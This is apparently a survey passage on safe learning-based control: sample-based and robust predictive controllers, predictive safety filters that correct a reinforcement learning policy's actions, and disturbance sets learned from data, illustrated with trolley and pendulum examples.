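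The predictive controller looks for one sequence of actions that keeps every sampled trajectory within tightened constraints and ends in a terminal set that is valid for all the samples. This alone does not guarantee recursive feasibility, because after a real step a poor sample may predict a quite different trajectory, and the old plan may no longer work for it. Prajapat and colleagues therefore have the controller predict again from the new state at each step and discard every sampled function whose trajectory has moved by more than a precomputed amount. They prove that the trajectory of a function within ε of the true dynamics never moves that far, so the controller always keeps that function. The shifted old plan is feasible for all the remaining functions. If the first optimisation has a solution, then with probability at least 1 − δ every later one has too, and the constraints hold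 for the whole run.

In a simulated lane change of 51 steps, the reachable sets became tighter as the number of samples grew from 200 to 20,000 to 20 million, and with enough samples the car could stay within the track. On the same problem, the ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues grew exponentially within 14 steps and then became too large to compute. In a second simulation, the controller brought a pendulum upright within its limits, with a stated safety probability of 99.9%. This required only 70 samples, which corresponds to a chance of about 9% that any one draw is close enough.

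The tests assume very small disturbances. The researchers also estimated the chance of a close draw by experiment instead of bounding it, so the stated probabilities depend on the accuracy of that estimate. Speed is another obstacle. One solver iteration for the pendulum took about 105 milliseconds with a graphics processor, while the simulated time step was 15 milliseconds.

Prajapat and colleagues also treat the case where the noise in the data has a known maximum. Given the norm bound, the constant C is then certain to be large enough, and log δ can replace log(δ/2) in the formula. The guarantee is still probabilistic, because all N draws may miss the true function.

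## The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger, from 2018

The controllers of Koller and colleagues and of Prajapat and colleagues choose every action by optimising a task objective over plans that they can certify. This works only if the controller can evaluate the objective during the optimisation, but in many reinforcement learning tasks the reward can only be measured after an attempt. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore left the task to an arbitrary policy and used predictive control only to check the policy's proposed actions. Seto and colleagues had suggested this division of labour in 1998, with a proven controller ready to take over from an experimental one. Later schemes of this kind computed a set of safe states in advance. The predictive filter instead searches at every step for a single safe plan from the current state.

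### The filter optimisation

At each step the policy proposes an action u_L. The filter measures the state x and solves

minimise |u_L − v(0)| over the planned actions v(0), …, v(N−1)

such that

- z(0) = x and z(i+1) = f(z(i), v(i)), where f is the nominal model;
- z(i) and v(i) are within the limits tightened for step i, for i = 0, …, N−1;
- z(N) is in the tightened terminal set.

Except for its objective, which does not affect the guarantee, this is an ordinary robust predictive controller. The objective contains only the first action, which the filter applies. The other actions form a backup plan. The filter seldom carries out this plan because it tries to compute a new one at the next step, but as long as the plan exists, the first action is in the safe set.

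Suppose the trolley is at 0.7 and the policy proposes 0.4. The model predicts a next position of 1.1, but the tightened limit for that step is 0.9, so the nearest acceptable action is 0.2. The filter applies 0.2, with a backup plan that would move the trolley from 0.9 to 0.85 and then to 0.825. If the policy had proposed 0.1, the filter would have applied it unchanged. If the filter applies 0.2 and the gust is 0.15 instead of 0.1, the trolley reaches 1.05, where the filter cannot compute an action.

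The 2018 linear filter uses the later version of the tube, in which the plan may start from a state other than the measured one. It gives the same answer here. The plan starts at 0.5 with an action of 0.3, and the feedback subtracts 0.1, leaving 0.2.

A plan that only has to reach safety can be short. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, give the example of a car, where a controller needs to plan only a little way ahead to check that the car can still brake to a low speed, but much further ahead to drive comfortably. The filter leaves the longer-term planning to the policy. It guarantees only that the system stays within its limits, and the objection of Koller and colleagues still applies, because the smallest correction can leave a system stuck where it is.

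### A tube and a terminal set from data

Given a disturbance set W, the linear filter provides a hard guarantee. When W is unknown, Wabersich and Zeilinger fit the tube directly to data. They record the differences between the system's actual states and those the model predicted. They then compute a small ellipsoid that the error under feedback cannot leave if every disturbance is one of those recorded.

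Wabersich and Zeilinger tested this in simulation on a mass-spring-damper system, using a model whose parameters were 20% off. From 600 measurements they obtained an ellipsoid that they say is valid for all possible disturbances with probability 0.97. The result they rely on is weaker. It limits the chance that a new disturbance, drawn in the same way as the recorded ones, violates the condition on the ellipsoid, but it cannot rule out that such disturbances exist. Fitting the tube to measurements therefore makes the guarantee probabilistic, although the theorem about the filter is deterministic.

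The terminal set can also grow with experience. The simplest choice is the tube's cross-section around the resting point, which is [−0.2, 0.2] for the trolley and requires a plan to end exactly at the centre. With a horizon of one step and planned actions of at most 0.4, the filter finds a plan only if the trolley is within 0.6 of the centre. Once it has found plans at −0.6 and 0.6, every position in between is safe, because for a linear system a weighted average of two safe plans is a safe plan for the same weighted average of their starting points. With [−0.6, 0.6] as the new terminal set, the same one-step filter finds a plan anywhere on the track. In the spring example, with a horizon of ten, the terminal set covered a significant part of the state space after 115 steps.

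### When no full-length plan exists

Later in 2018, Wabersich and Zeilinger extended the filter to nonlinear models in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. They also weakened the usual requirement on the terminal set. Once the system has entered the set, a known controller must keep the system within its limits forever, but the system may leave the set again.

Their pendulum example shows why this is convenient. The terminal set contains the states within 30 degrees of hanging straight down at no more than 30 degrees per second, and the terminal controller applies no input. A pendulum released at 30 degrees soon swings much faster than 30 degrees per second and so leaves the set, but it remains safe because friction keeps it from swinging out further than where it started. An engineer can write down such a set from common sense, without computing anything.

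The disadvantage is that recursive feasibility fails. The usual proof extends the old plan by one step inside the terminal set, which is impossible if the system may have to leave that set. The algorithm therefore distinguishes three cases. Suppose the horizon N is 20 and the filter last found a full-length plan at step 100.

1. If the optimisation has a solution with the full horizon of 20, the filter applies its first action and records the current step as the latest success.
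2. If it has none, the filter solves the same problem with a shorter horizon: 19 at step 101, 18 at step 102, and so on down to 1 at step 119. With a perfect model a solution must exist, because the rest of the plan from step 100 still satisfies all the limits and still ends in the terminal set.
3. If there has been no full-length plan by step 120, the system has arrived in the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over.

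The filter tries the full horizon first at every step, so it returns to normal operation as soon as it can. If it has to shorten the horizon, it still chooses the safe action closest to the policy's proposal. In the same situation, the linear version instead replays its stored plan, as the controller of Koller and colleagues does.

### Margins for a nonlinear model

For a linear model, the designer can compute the tube from a fixed feedback gain. A nonlinear system has no single matrix that describes how errors shrink, so Wabersich and Zeilinger adopt a method by Köhler and colleagues that needs only two numbers, a rate ρ and a size ε.

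The rate comes from an assumption about how well a controller could steer the system back to a plan. Let V(x, z) measure the squared distance between a state x and a planned state z, up to constant factors:

c_l |x − z|² ≤ V(x, z) ≤ c_u |x − z|²

The assumption is that, in the model, some correcting action makes V shrink by a factor ρ < 1 at each step for small deviations, and that the correction is at most proportional to the deviation. The distance then shrinks by a factor of about √ρ per step. The designer can verify the assumption by linearising the model around every state and action. They don't have to program the correcting controller, because the proof uses it only to show that a new plan exists, and the optimisation finds a plan without it.

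The designer scales each limit so that it reads "at most 1", and the filter tightens it at step i of the plan to 1 − ε(i), with

ε(0) = 0, ε(i+1) = ε(i) + (√ρ)ⁱ ε

which adds up to

ε(i) = ε (1 − (√ρ)ⁱ) / (1 − √ρ)

For the trolley, the feedback halves each error, so √ρ = 0.5, and ε is the size of a gust, 0.1. The formula gives 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, approaching 0.2. These are the radii of the trolley's tube, and the tightened limits on its positions and actions are also the same as before.

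The proof also follows the linear one. A model error moves the real state away from the first planned state. The correcting controller steers back towards the old plan, so at step i of the new plan the deviation has shrunk to (√ρ)ⁱ times its initial size. The old plan had a margin of ε(i+1) at that point, and the new one requires only ε(i). The difference is (√ρ)ⁱ ε, which covers the deviation if the model error was small enough relative to ε.

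### Plans where the model is trusted

A learned model is accurate in some regions and poor in others, so Wabersich and Zeilinger let the designer fix an allowed error set, and their filter forbids plans that pass through regions where the error might fall outside that set. A single error bound for all regions would have to be as large as the worst error anywhere, and the resulting safety margins would leave little room for planning.

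For this, the filter needs a confidence map, which assigns to every state and action a set of errors the model might make there. At each step of the plan, this set must fit inside the allowed error set, which the filter tightens by the same factor 1 − ε(i). The map must also change gradually, so that a small shift cannot suddenly move the plan into a region of large errors.

The paper's model has unknown parameters θ, and data sharpen a prior belief about them. The designer takes a region that contains the true θ with probability p. At each state and action, the confidence map is the set of differences between the predictions of all the models in this region and the prediction of the average model. Under a bound on the RKHS norm, a Gaussian process can provide a similar map. For neural networks trained on plenty of data everywhere, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest using the same error set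 at every point, which gives up the advantage of the map. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) returns to neural networks.

Suppose the Gaussian process has only one wind measurement, taken at the centre of the track, and the designer uses two standard deviations as the confidence map and allows errors of up to 10 cm. With the trolley's values of ε and ρ, the tightened allowance is 9 cm at the first planned step and 8.5 cm at the second. Two standard deviations reach these values at about 64 cm and 56 cm from the centre, so the planned position has to stay within those distances at the two steps, although the track itself would permit 90 cm and 85 cm. As the trolley moves outwards it collects data, the standard deviation falls, and the permitted region grows. The designer does not have to compute the region, and the filter automatically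 uses the new map after each model update.

### What is random in Theorem 4.6

The main result of Wabersich and Zeilinger, Theorem 4.6, assumes a terminal set, a rate ρ and a confidence map as described. For every ε > 0 there is then an error size ê > 0 with the following property. If no error in the allowed set is larger than ê, and the optimisation has a solution at the first step, then the filter ensures

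Pr( x(k) and u(k) are within their limits for every k ≥ 0 ) ≥ p

whatever the policy proposes. Unlike the probability in a chance constraint, this one covers the whole run, however long.

The only random quantity here is θ, because the system has no noise, it starts in a known state, and the filter measures every state exactly. The probability therefore describes the designer's uncertainty about which system they have, not variation between runs. If a machine's true parameters lie in the confidence region, every run on that machine is safe; otherwise the theorem does not guarantee the safety of any run.

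The model error also has to lie within the confidence map at all time steps at once, so a map that contains the error with probability 0.99 at each step separately is not enough. A uniform error bound meets this requirement. A confidence region for θ also meets it, because θ never changes. The region contains the true value with probability at least p, and the rest of the proof is deterministic.

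Learning complicates this because each model update produces a new confidence region, which may miss the true θ even if the previous one did not. If a designer updates the model before each of eight episodes and uses p = 0.99 every time, adding the eight 1% risks gives a guarantee of only 92% for all eight together.

The theorem establishes that a suitable ê exists. The proof also gives a formula, the smallest of five bounds. The one for the state limits is

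ê ≤ √(c_l / c_u) · ε / ‖A_x‖

where ‖A_x‖ reflects the scaling of the limits. For the trolley this is 0.1, the size of the largest gust. For a nonlinear machine someone has to determine c_l, c_u, ρ and the rate at which the confidence map changes. If the resulting ê is small and the model still poor, the first optimisation has no solution, and the filter cannot start until there are more data or a different tightening.

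### The pendulum test

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that a policy had to swing up from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees). The angle had to stay between −60 and 185 degrees, so the pendulum could overshoot upright by at most 5 degrees. The motor was too weak to hold the pendulum horizontal, so the policy had to build up momentum first. The initial model used only data from around the hanging position.

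The policy applied full torque in one direction and then in the other, and only the switching time was learned. Each episode lasted 70 steps of 0.05 seconds. The model was a regression on nine polynomial terms, updated after each episode. The filter planned 20 steps ahead, or one second, and solved its optimisation in real time.

The pendulum reached the upright position after eight episodes and never broke the limits, whereas the same policy broke them without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

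The test shows that the method can work with little initial data. It does not confirm the theorem, because Wabersich and Zeilinger did not establish its conditions for the pendulum. They chose ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02 by experiment. Their procedure draws starting states and parameters at random from the current belief, simulates the filter on each, and reduces the allowed error until no simulation breaks a limit. This check is statistical, so even 300 simulations without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of about 1%.

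The confidence map was a box given by the standard deviations of the two predicted states. If the two errors are normal and independent, a box of one standard deviation in each direction contains them with a probability of only about 47% at a single point, whereas the theorem requires the errors to be contained at all points at once. The true equations also contain a sine, which the polynomial model can only approximate, so no θ describes the pendulum exactly. The filter also allowed errors of up to 0.02, but the proof's bound for the terminal set permits at most 0.0105 if the limits of that set are scaled like the others. The bounds in the proof are sufficient but not necessary, so the pendulum may still have been safe, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

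The values of ρ and ε also make it possible to calculate the cost of caution. Since √0.99 is about 0.995, the margins hardly level off within any useful horizon:

| Step of the plan | Share of each limit removed | Permitted planned angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −60 to 185 degrees |
| 1 | 2% | −59 to 181 degrees |
| 2 | 4% | −58 to 178 degrees |
| 20 | 38% | −37 to 114 degrees |
| 57 | 99% | about −0.4 to 1.2 degrees |
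| 58 | over 100% | none |

No backup plan may stay upright, because the upper limit is below 180 degrees from the second step on. By step 20, the terminal set has shrunk from 30 degrees on either side to about 19. No plan of 58 steps, or 2.9 seconds, can exist, although a longer horizon normally gives a predictive controller more freedom. For the trolley, whose feedback halves every error, the margins never exceed 20%. The formula takes little computation, but it limits the filter to a short horizon on systems whose errors decay slowly.

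### Noise without a bound

Theorem 4.6 excludes random noise, and the linear filter of 2018 requires noise with a known maximum, which normally distributed noise does not have. In 2019 Wabersich and colleagues adapted the linear filter to this case. Their model is

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w_θ + w_s

where w_θ is the model error, which stays in a bounded set at all times with a stated probability, and w_s is noise that may be arbitrarily large.

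Any scheme that starts its plan from the measured state will eventually fail under such noise, since sooner or later a large disturbance will put the state where no plan exists. The 2019 filter never resets the plan to the measurement. It simulates the nominal state z on its own, from the first step onwards, and chooses v so as to minimise

|u_L − v − K(x − z)|

where K is the feedback gain (here with its sign included), so that the system receives the action v + K(x − z). Noise does not enter the constraints, only the cost, so if the first optimisation has a solution, every later one has too, however large the noise.

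The tube now has two parts. One covers the model error with probability p_θ for all time, as in robust control. The other covers the accumulated noise with probability p_s at each individual step. Their sum contains the real deviation with probability at least p_θ·p_s at each step. If the trolley's model is exact, its gusts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and errors halve at each step, then the standard deviation of the trolley's deviation settles at 5/√0.75, or 5.8 cm. An interval of 13.4 cm on either side contains the deviation with probability 98%, so the plan may use the inner 86.6 cm of each half of the track.

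The guarantee is weaker than that of Theorem 4.6 because it holds for each time step separately. The actions also stay within their limits only with a stated probability. A real motor cannot exceed its limit, so in the rare steps where the formula gives an action beyond that limit, the error no longer follows the equation in the proof.

The researchers tested this version on a simulated car that learned to follow a winding line on a narrow road, where it could stray at most one metre to either side. They built the model and the 98% tube from 30 seconds of driving data, and the filter planned three seconds ahead. Without the filter, the car left the road in many of the first 30 learning episodes. With the filter, it stayed on the road in all of them, which is better than the guarantee alone would suggest. Over 100 repetitions, the car learned slightly more slowly on average with the filter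 and ended with slightly worse performance.

The tightened limits reduced performance mainly by restricting acceleration. In the filter's plans, the car could use 87 cm of each metre of road, but it could accelerate at only 0.44 metres per second squared instead of 2. As with the pendulum, the guarantee does not strictly apply to this test, because the researchers' method for constructing the model error set assumes that the true system is linear with unknown coefficients, and the simulated car is not linear.

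### The journal version and larger systems

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) published the nonlinear filter in *Automatica* as *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*. The optimisation and the three cases are the same as in 2018, but the safety requirement now covers an episode of finite length instead of an unlimited run, and the starting state may be random with a known distribution. This suits the usual practice of updating the model between episodes, since each episode has its own probability of safety. The journal version also adds a factor γ between 0 and 1 that lets the designer scale the allowed error set up or down.

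Besides the pendulum, Wabersich and Zeilinger use a simulated quadrotor with 12 states and four actions, which has to learn to approach a landing position quickly, to demonstrate that the method scales. When reachability analysis is used to compute the safe set in advance, the computation grows exponentially with the number of states. A grid with only ten points per state would have 10¹² points for the quadrotor. The filter solves one optimisation per time step instead of representing the safe set. This optimisation is about the same size as that of an ordinary predictive controller without uncertainty, but it has to finish before each action is due.

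### Recovery after a violation

As with the trolley at 1.05, all these filters can fail if a disturbance is larger than the designer assumed. The optimisation may then have no solution, just when the system most needs a sensible action. The shorter horizons do not help, because they too require the system to start inside the limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a way to bring the system back within the limits.

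With softened constraints, the filter first computes the smallest violations ξ(0), …, ξ(N) for which a plan exists, then finds the action closest to the proposal among the plans with those violations. A solution always exists, but softening by itself does not force the system to return to safety. If a plan contains a violation five steps ahead, the same plan one step later contains the same violation four steps ahead, so the total violation has not changed.

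Two modifications make the total decrease. The first tightens the limits on the planned states by a small amount Δ(i) that grows with every step of the plan. As a planned state moves one step closer to the present, its limit becomes slightly looser, so the filter has to accept a smaller violation. The second requires the terminal set to have a control barrier function h_f that is at most zero inside the set. Outside the set, within a certain surrounding region, some permitted action can always reduce h_f. A plan that ends outside the terminal set can then end closer to it at the next step.

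The new problem is to minimise

h(x) = α ξ(N) + |ξ(0)| + … + |ξ(N−1)|

over all plans that respect the limits on the actions, which remain strict. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, for a large enough weight α, the minimum h(x) is itself a control barrier function, on a region at least as large as that of h_f. It is zero for the states from which a plan without violations exists, and outside them it falls at every step. The filter first computes the violations, which depend only on the state, so this can run while the policy is still working out its proposal. It then solves the usual problem with the limits relaxed by exactly those amounts.

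Suppose the trolley is at 1.05, Δ(i) = 0.01·i and the policy proposes 0.2. The current violation of 0.05 is unavoidable, but all later violations can be avoided. The next planned position must therefore be at most 0.99, so the filter applies −0.06 instead. If the trolley were at 1.6, the strongest permitted action would bring it to 1.1 and the next action would return it to the track, while h would fall from 0.71 to 0.1 and then to zero.

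In simulation, Wabersich and Zeilinger started an unstable linear system and a model of a car from the edge of the region the theorem covers. The car had to stay within two metres of the centre line. All the trajectories returned to the safe states.

The proof assumes an exact model and no further disturbances after the first, and it doesn't bound how long the return takes. The recovery problem also uses no tube. With the margins above, the trolley could rest at 0.99, where an ordinary gust of 0.1 would push it off the track again. It would come back each time, but a filter with the full margin of 0.1 would have prevented the violation. A designer who wants both recovery and constraint satisfaction under ordinary gusts therefore still needs a disturbance set that covers those gusts.

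Constructing the terminal function also takes work. Wabersich and Zeilinger compute a quadratic one from a linearised model, then check it on the nonlinear system by searching for the worst case. This search requires globally solving an optimisation problem that may have many local solutions. In practice, they suggest starting the search from many random points and accepting that it will find the worst case only with high probability.

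## Disturbance sets built from data: Zanon and Gros, from 2019

A designer who puts a predictive filter behind a policy must maintain both and also supply the disturbance set. In 2019, Zanon and Gros merged the two components by making the policy itself a robust predictive controller. Reinforcement learning tunes the controller's parameters, including its disturbance set, which must fit every transition the system has made so far.

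### The controller as the policy

Most reinforcement learning algorithms use a neural network to represent the expected total cost Q(x, u). Zanon and Gros use the controller's optimisation instead. The lowest cost the controller can find for a plan that begins with u is its estimate of Q(x, u). The lowest cost it can find when the first action is left free is its estimate of V(x), the value of the state, and the first action of that plan is the policy's action. That action always belongs to a plan within the tightened limits, so the policy is safe from the first training step if the disturbance set is right.

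The nominal model is affine, which means linear plus a constant offset b:

z(i+1) = A z(i) + B v(i) + b

As with the linear model, any nonlinearity counts as disturbance. Learning can adjust the weights in the cost, the model (A, B and b), the feedback gain K and the disturbance set W. After a transition from x to x⁺ under action u, Q-learning computes the gap

L(x, u) + γ V(x⁺) − Q(x, u)

and changes the parameters so as to shrink its square. This requires the derivative of the optimal cost with respect to every parameter. Once the solver has found a plan, it can compute these derivatives at little extra expense.

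Gros and Zanon had already proved that a predictive controller with a flexible enough cost can represent the optimal policy exactly, even if its model is wrong. In the robust version, this holds only for states where the tightened problem has a solution. Tuning the cost can therefore compensate for a crude model, but not for a disturbance set so large that it rules out the best states.

The controller also has to explore, so Zanon and Gros add a random term to its cost function, such as a penalty on the distance between the first action and a randomly chosen one. This resembles a predictive safety filter applied to random actions. The constraints don't change, so exploratory actions are as safe as any others.

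### The safe-design constraint

A smaller W means narrower margins and usually a lower cost, so an algorithm that adjusted W without constraint would tend to shrink it until it offered no protection. Zanon and Gros prevent this with what they call the safe-design constraint. Ideally, the controller's predicted set of next states would contain every next state the real system could reach, for every state and action. Checking this requires knowing the real system, so the algorithm instead allows only parameter updates that keep every transition observed so far inside the predicted sets.

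Each observed transition gives one disturbance,

w(k) = x(k+1) − A x(k) − B u(k) − b

and W is a polytope, the set of all w that satisfy a list of linear inequalities M w ≤ m. The safe-design constraint is then

M w(k) ≤ m for every observed k

Since w(k) is known, these inequalities are linear in the unknowns M and m. An ordinary learning step becomes a constrained optimisation, which also keeps the cost well behaved. The algorithm moves only part of the way from the old parameters to the new optimum, and every point on that path also satisfies the inequalities because they are linear.

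Suppose the wind always pushes the trolley by between −9 and −7 centimetres per step. With the fixed set of ±10 cm, the trolley could reach only about 0.82 against a wind of −8 cm. Zanon and Gros's method could learn the offset b = −8 cm and a disturbance set from −1 to 1 cm. The planned next position can then be as high as 0.99, so the trolley can work within two centimetres of the end of the track.

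Learning b is easy because changing it shifts every recorded disturbance by the same amount. Changing A or B shifts each disturbance by an amount that depends on the state and action recorded with it, so the algorithm would have to keep the full record and recompute every entry. Both of the paper's simulations keep A and B fixed. Zanon and Gros suggest an extension that uses a fixed model for safety and other, possibly nonlinear models for the cost, much like the division Aswani and colleagues had made.

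### Computing margins and storing data

Whenever W or K changes, the controller needs new margins. Write the limits as C x + D u + c ≤ 0. For limit number i, the margin at step k of the plan is

d(i, k) = Σ max (C − DK)ᵢ (A − BK)ʲ w, summed over j = 0, …, k−1, with each maximum taken over w in W

Each term is the worst effect that a disturbance j steps earlier can still have on this limit. Finding it means solving a linear program, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints, with only as many unknowns as the system has states. The programs are independent, so a computer can solve them in parallel. For the trolley with W from −1 to 1 cm and K = 0.5, the terms for either end of the track are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 cm, which give margins of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 cm. In the researchers' partly optimised code, computing the margins took about twice as long as solving the control problem.

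The safe-design constraint has one set of inequalities for every observed transition, and a machine that samples quickly soon accumulates millions of transitions. With a fixed model, the algorithm can discard the states and actions and keep only the disturbances. It can also discard every disturbance inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex set that contains them), because any polytope that contains the hull's corners also contains the rest. Zanon and Gros prove that no smaller selection of the data would impose the same restrictions on W. For the trolley, the algorithm needs to keep only the smallest and largest disturbances so far.

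The algorithm solves another linear program to decide whether a new disturbance lies in the hull. It writes the new point as a non-negative weighted sum of the stored corners and minimizes the total weight. If the hull contains zero, the point is inside exactly when the total is at most 1. With corners at −1 and 1 cm, a disturbance of 0.6 cm has a total weight of 0.6, so the algorithm can discard it. A disturbance of 18 cm has a total weight of 18 and becomes a new corner. The number of corners can still grow without limit, though more slowly than the number of transitions.

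The hull would be the least cautious choice for W, but it usually has too many faces for quick computation. Zanon and Gros therefore give W a small, fixed number of faces, which means it cannot fit the data closely on every side. They use reinforcement learning to place the faces where they improve performance on the task, whereas classical methods minimise the volume of the set.

### The two simulations

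The first simulated system has two states, position and speed, each limited to between −1 and 1, and the controller plans 20 steps ahead. The true disturbance set is a regular octagon and the hull of the data has 28 faces, but W may have only four. In a run of 200 steps, the target position is 1 from step 25 to step 120 and −1 otherwise. W starts out conservative, and learning shrinks it at first. At step 34, the tightened upper limit on position begins to keep the system from reaching its target. From then on, learning fits W more closely to the upper right of the octagon and less closely to the lower left. The long-run margin at the upper limit falls by about 0.019, or 2% of the distance from the centre to the limit. In a further run, the algorithm also learned the feedback gain, which enlarged the terminal set and improved performance.

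The second system is a nonlinear model of an industrial evaporator. Its states are the product concentration, which must stay between 25 and 100, and a pressure, which must stay between 40 and 80. Without disturbances, the plant runs most cheaply when the concentration is at its lower limit of 25, so any margin above that limit raises the operating cost. One concentration, one flow and two temperatures vary at random within known ranges. The nominal model is a linearisation at the cheapest operating point, and W must cover both the random variation and the linearisation error. Over 10,000 samples, the algorithm adjusted the cost, W and K until they settled. W grew in one direction, and together with the new gain this moved the terminal set towards the cheapest operating point.

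The simulations show that learning can reshape W for the task at hand. They are weak evidence about safety, since Zanon and Gros describe how the sets change but do not report how many violations occurred. They also do not report how much the cost fell.

### Updates while the system is running

The proof of recursive feasibility applies to fixed parameters, so after an update the new problem may have no solution at the current state. Zanon and Gros propose accepting an update only if the new problem is feasible there, taking a smaller step, or adding feasibility as a constraint on learning. Each option works because the proof applies again from any state where the new problem has a solution. They did not encounter infeasible updates in their simulations.

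The check is necessary because switching between safe policies can be unsafe. Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues, including Gros, also stress this point in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025). For the trolley, the controller u = −0.5x is safe on the whole track, but u = −x is safe only within half a metre of the centre. Switching from the first controller to the second at x = 0.8 would require an action of −0.8, when the limit is 0.5. In *Learning for MPC with stability & safety guarantees*, Gros and Zanon (2022) developed a general theory of how updates can preserve both safety and stability, and tested it in simulation on a linear tube-based controller.

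### Fundamental Limitation 1

The sample-based constraint covers only transitions already observed, but safety depends on future ones. Zanon and Gros call this gap Fundamental Limitation 1, and no finite data set can close it without further assumptions.

This is because any record is compatible with more than one system. Suppose two tracks are identical except that on one, a door opens once in a million steps on average and lets in a gust that causes a 30 cm disturbance. There is a 99% chance that the door stays shut for 10,000 steps, in which case the records from the two tracks look the same. A disturbance set fitted to those records can be correct for only one of the tracks. Later work on bounded noise avoids this limitation by assuming that the unknown function is smooth to a known degree.

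To express what remains, Zanon and Gros define two quantities. The first, χ, is the probability that the next state falls outside the predicted set, in the worst state and under the worst action. The set is valid if χ = 0. The second, η, is the probability that χ = 0 given the data D:

η(D) = Pr( χ = 0 | D )

As in Theorem 4.6 of Wabersich and Zeilinger, this probability describes uncertainty about which system the designer has. The main theorem says that

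Pr( the system ever violates a constraint ) ≤ 1 − η(D)

and they call such a policy η-safe. The bound covers the whole run. The printed proof blurs the distinction between W and the hull of the data, which may be smaller, but the bound follows if one uses W throughout. If W is valid, the robust controller never violates a constraint, and the probability that W is not valid is 1 − η.

The theorem does not give a value for η, and Zanon and Gros acknowledge that η is difficult to compute in general. It can even be zero if the set fits the data tightly. If gusts are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, the largest possible gust almost certainly exceeds the largest one observed. After 100 gusts, the next one has a 2/101 chance, or about 2%, of falling outside the observed range, and there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the next 100 will. A designer can add a margin around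 the data, but the data do not determine how wide it must be.

Treating nonlinearity as disturbance makes the problem harder, because the errors then depend on where the system has been. If the trolley's model misses a term of 0.1x², the error is at most 2.5 cm within half a metre of the centre but reaches 10 cm at the ends of the track. Data from the middle would not include these larger errors, and a policy that improves with training is likely to move into new regions. Zanon and Gros assume that the data are informative enough to recover the true set in the limit of infinite data, and leave justifying this assumption to other work.

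### When a transition falls outside the set

If a new disturbance violates one of the inequalities that define W, the controller at once moves the corresponding face outwards until the set contains it:

mᵢ ← max( mᵢ, Mᵢ w(k) )

The wider margins may leave the next optimisation without a solution. The controller therefore lets all future states in the plan exceed their limits by amounts σ ≥ 0 and adds a penalty proportional to σ to the objective. With a large enough finite penalty weight, the softened problem gives the same solution as the strict one whenever the strict one has a solution. Limits that involve only the actions stay strict.

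Suppose the trolley has learned the offset of −8 cm and the set from −1 to 1 cm. It plans to be at 0.99, and the wind suddenly reverses to +10 cm. Relative to the learned offset, the disturbance is 18 cm, so the trolley ends up at 1.17, 17 cm past the end of the track. With the original set of ±10 cm, it would have stayed on the track. The controller now extends W to run from −1 to 18 cm, which lowers the limit on the next planned position to 0.82. At 1.17 only the softened problem has a solution, and an action of −0.27 is enough to bring the trolley back.

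Softening keeps the controller running, but the guarantee had already failed when the gust struck. Zanon and Gros expect that safety "is typically quickly recovered", because W adapts immediately. They do not prove that the system returns to its limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger later proved this for their own recovery scheme under an exact model. The size of the violation depends on how far the new disturbance exceeds the old ones. If the wind had stayed between −9 and −7 cm, with all values equally likely, a set fitted to 100 gusts would miss each end of the range by only about 0.2 mm on average.

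### Hard or probabilistic

Zanon and Gros describe their algorithm as "strictly satisfying a set of prescribed constraints given the available data". Krasowski and colleagues list it among the methods with probabilistic guarantees, which they describe as using models that identify the probability that an action is safe. That description does not fit this controller, which works with sets and never computes such a probability. The classification is still right when the disturbance set W is built from data, because the proof guarantees constraint satisfaction only for disturbances in W. Whether W contains every real disturbance is a matter of probability, which the method does not quantify.

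The same controller can have a hard guarantee that the constraints hold if W is based on a known limit on the errors instead of on data. An engineer may know such a limit from the specification of a motor or the physics of a process. The guarantee remains valid after learning only if every update keeps W large enough to contain all possible disturbances. The safe-design constraint does not require this, so the algorithm can remove any part of the original W where no disturbance has yet occurred.

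Gao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC*, put a number on what such a cut costs. Like the earlier *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023), their method starts from a known but overly cautious disturbance set. It fits a smaller version of this set to the data, scaling each face separately, and enlarges it whenever a new disturbance falls outside. They assume that the linear model is exact and that the disturbances are independent draws from one distribution. For a system with two states and an outer set with six faces, the results, at 95% confidence, are:

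| Initial samples | Bound on the chance that a new disturbance falls outside the learned set |
|---|---|
| 100 | 17.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.74% |
| 10,000 | 0.17% |

The bound applies to each step, so even with 10,000 samples it guarantees only an 84% chance that all disturbances in a run of 100 steps stay inside the set. In simulations of a vehicle following another, Gao and colleagues ran the controller 100 times for each sample size, starting from the edge of the region where a plan exists. The controller found a solution at every step of every run. The smaller set also allowed it to start from states for which no plan exists under the cautious set. A designer who uses the smaller set for this reason exchanges a hard guarantee for a probabilistic one. The assumption of independent draws also excludes the linearisation errors that Zanon and Gros put into W.

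### Set-membership estimation with a known bound

The safe-design constraint is a form of set-membership estimation, which keeps every description of a system that is consistent with all the data. In its more common form, the designer knows the bound on the disturbance and the algorithm learns the model. Suppose the trolley moves by g·u + w, where the gain g is unknown and gusts never exceed 10 cm. If an action of 0.5 moves it by 55 cm, g must be between 0.9 and 1.3. If the same action later moves it by 42 cm, g must also be between 0.64 and 1.04, which leaves 0.9 to 1.04. New observations can never widen the range, and it always contains the true gain if the bound on the gusts is correct. A disturbance set learned from data alone instead starts too small and grows whenever an observed disturbance falls outside it.

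Controllers that use the common form can therefore keep a hard guarantee while they learn. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026) starts with known sets for the disturbance and for the matrices A and B, and narrows the set for A and B as data arrive. If the adapted problem has no solution, the controller falls back on a robust plan for the original sets. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (2023) gave the first finite-data convergence rates for such estimates in linear systems. *On the Sample Complexity of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (2024) extended the analysis to disturbances bounded by general convex sets, and left learning a tight bound on the disturbance itself to future work.

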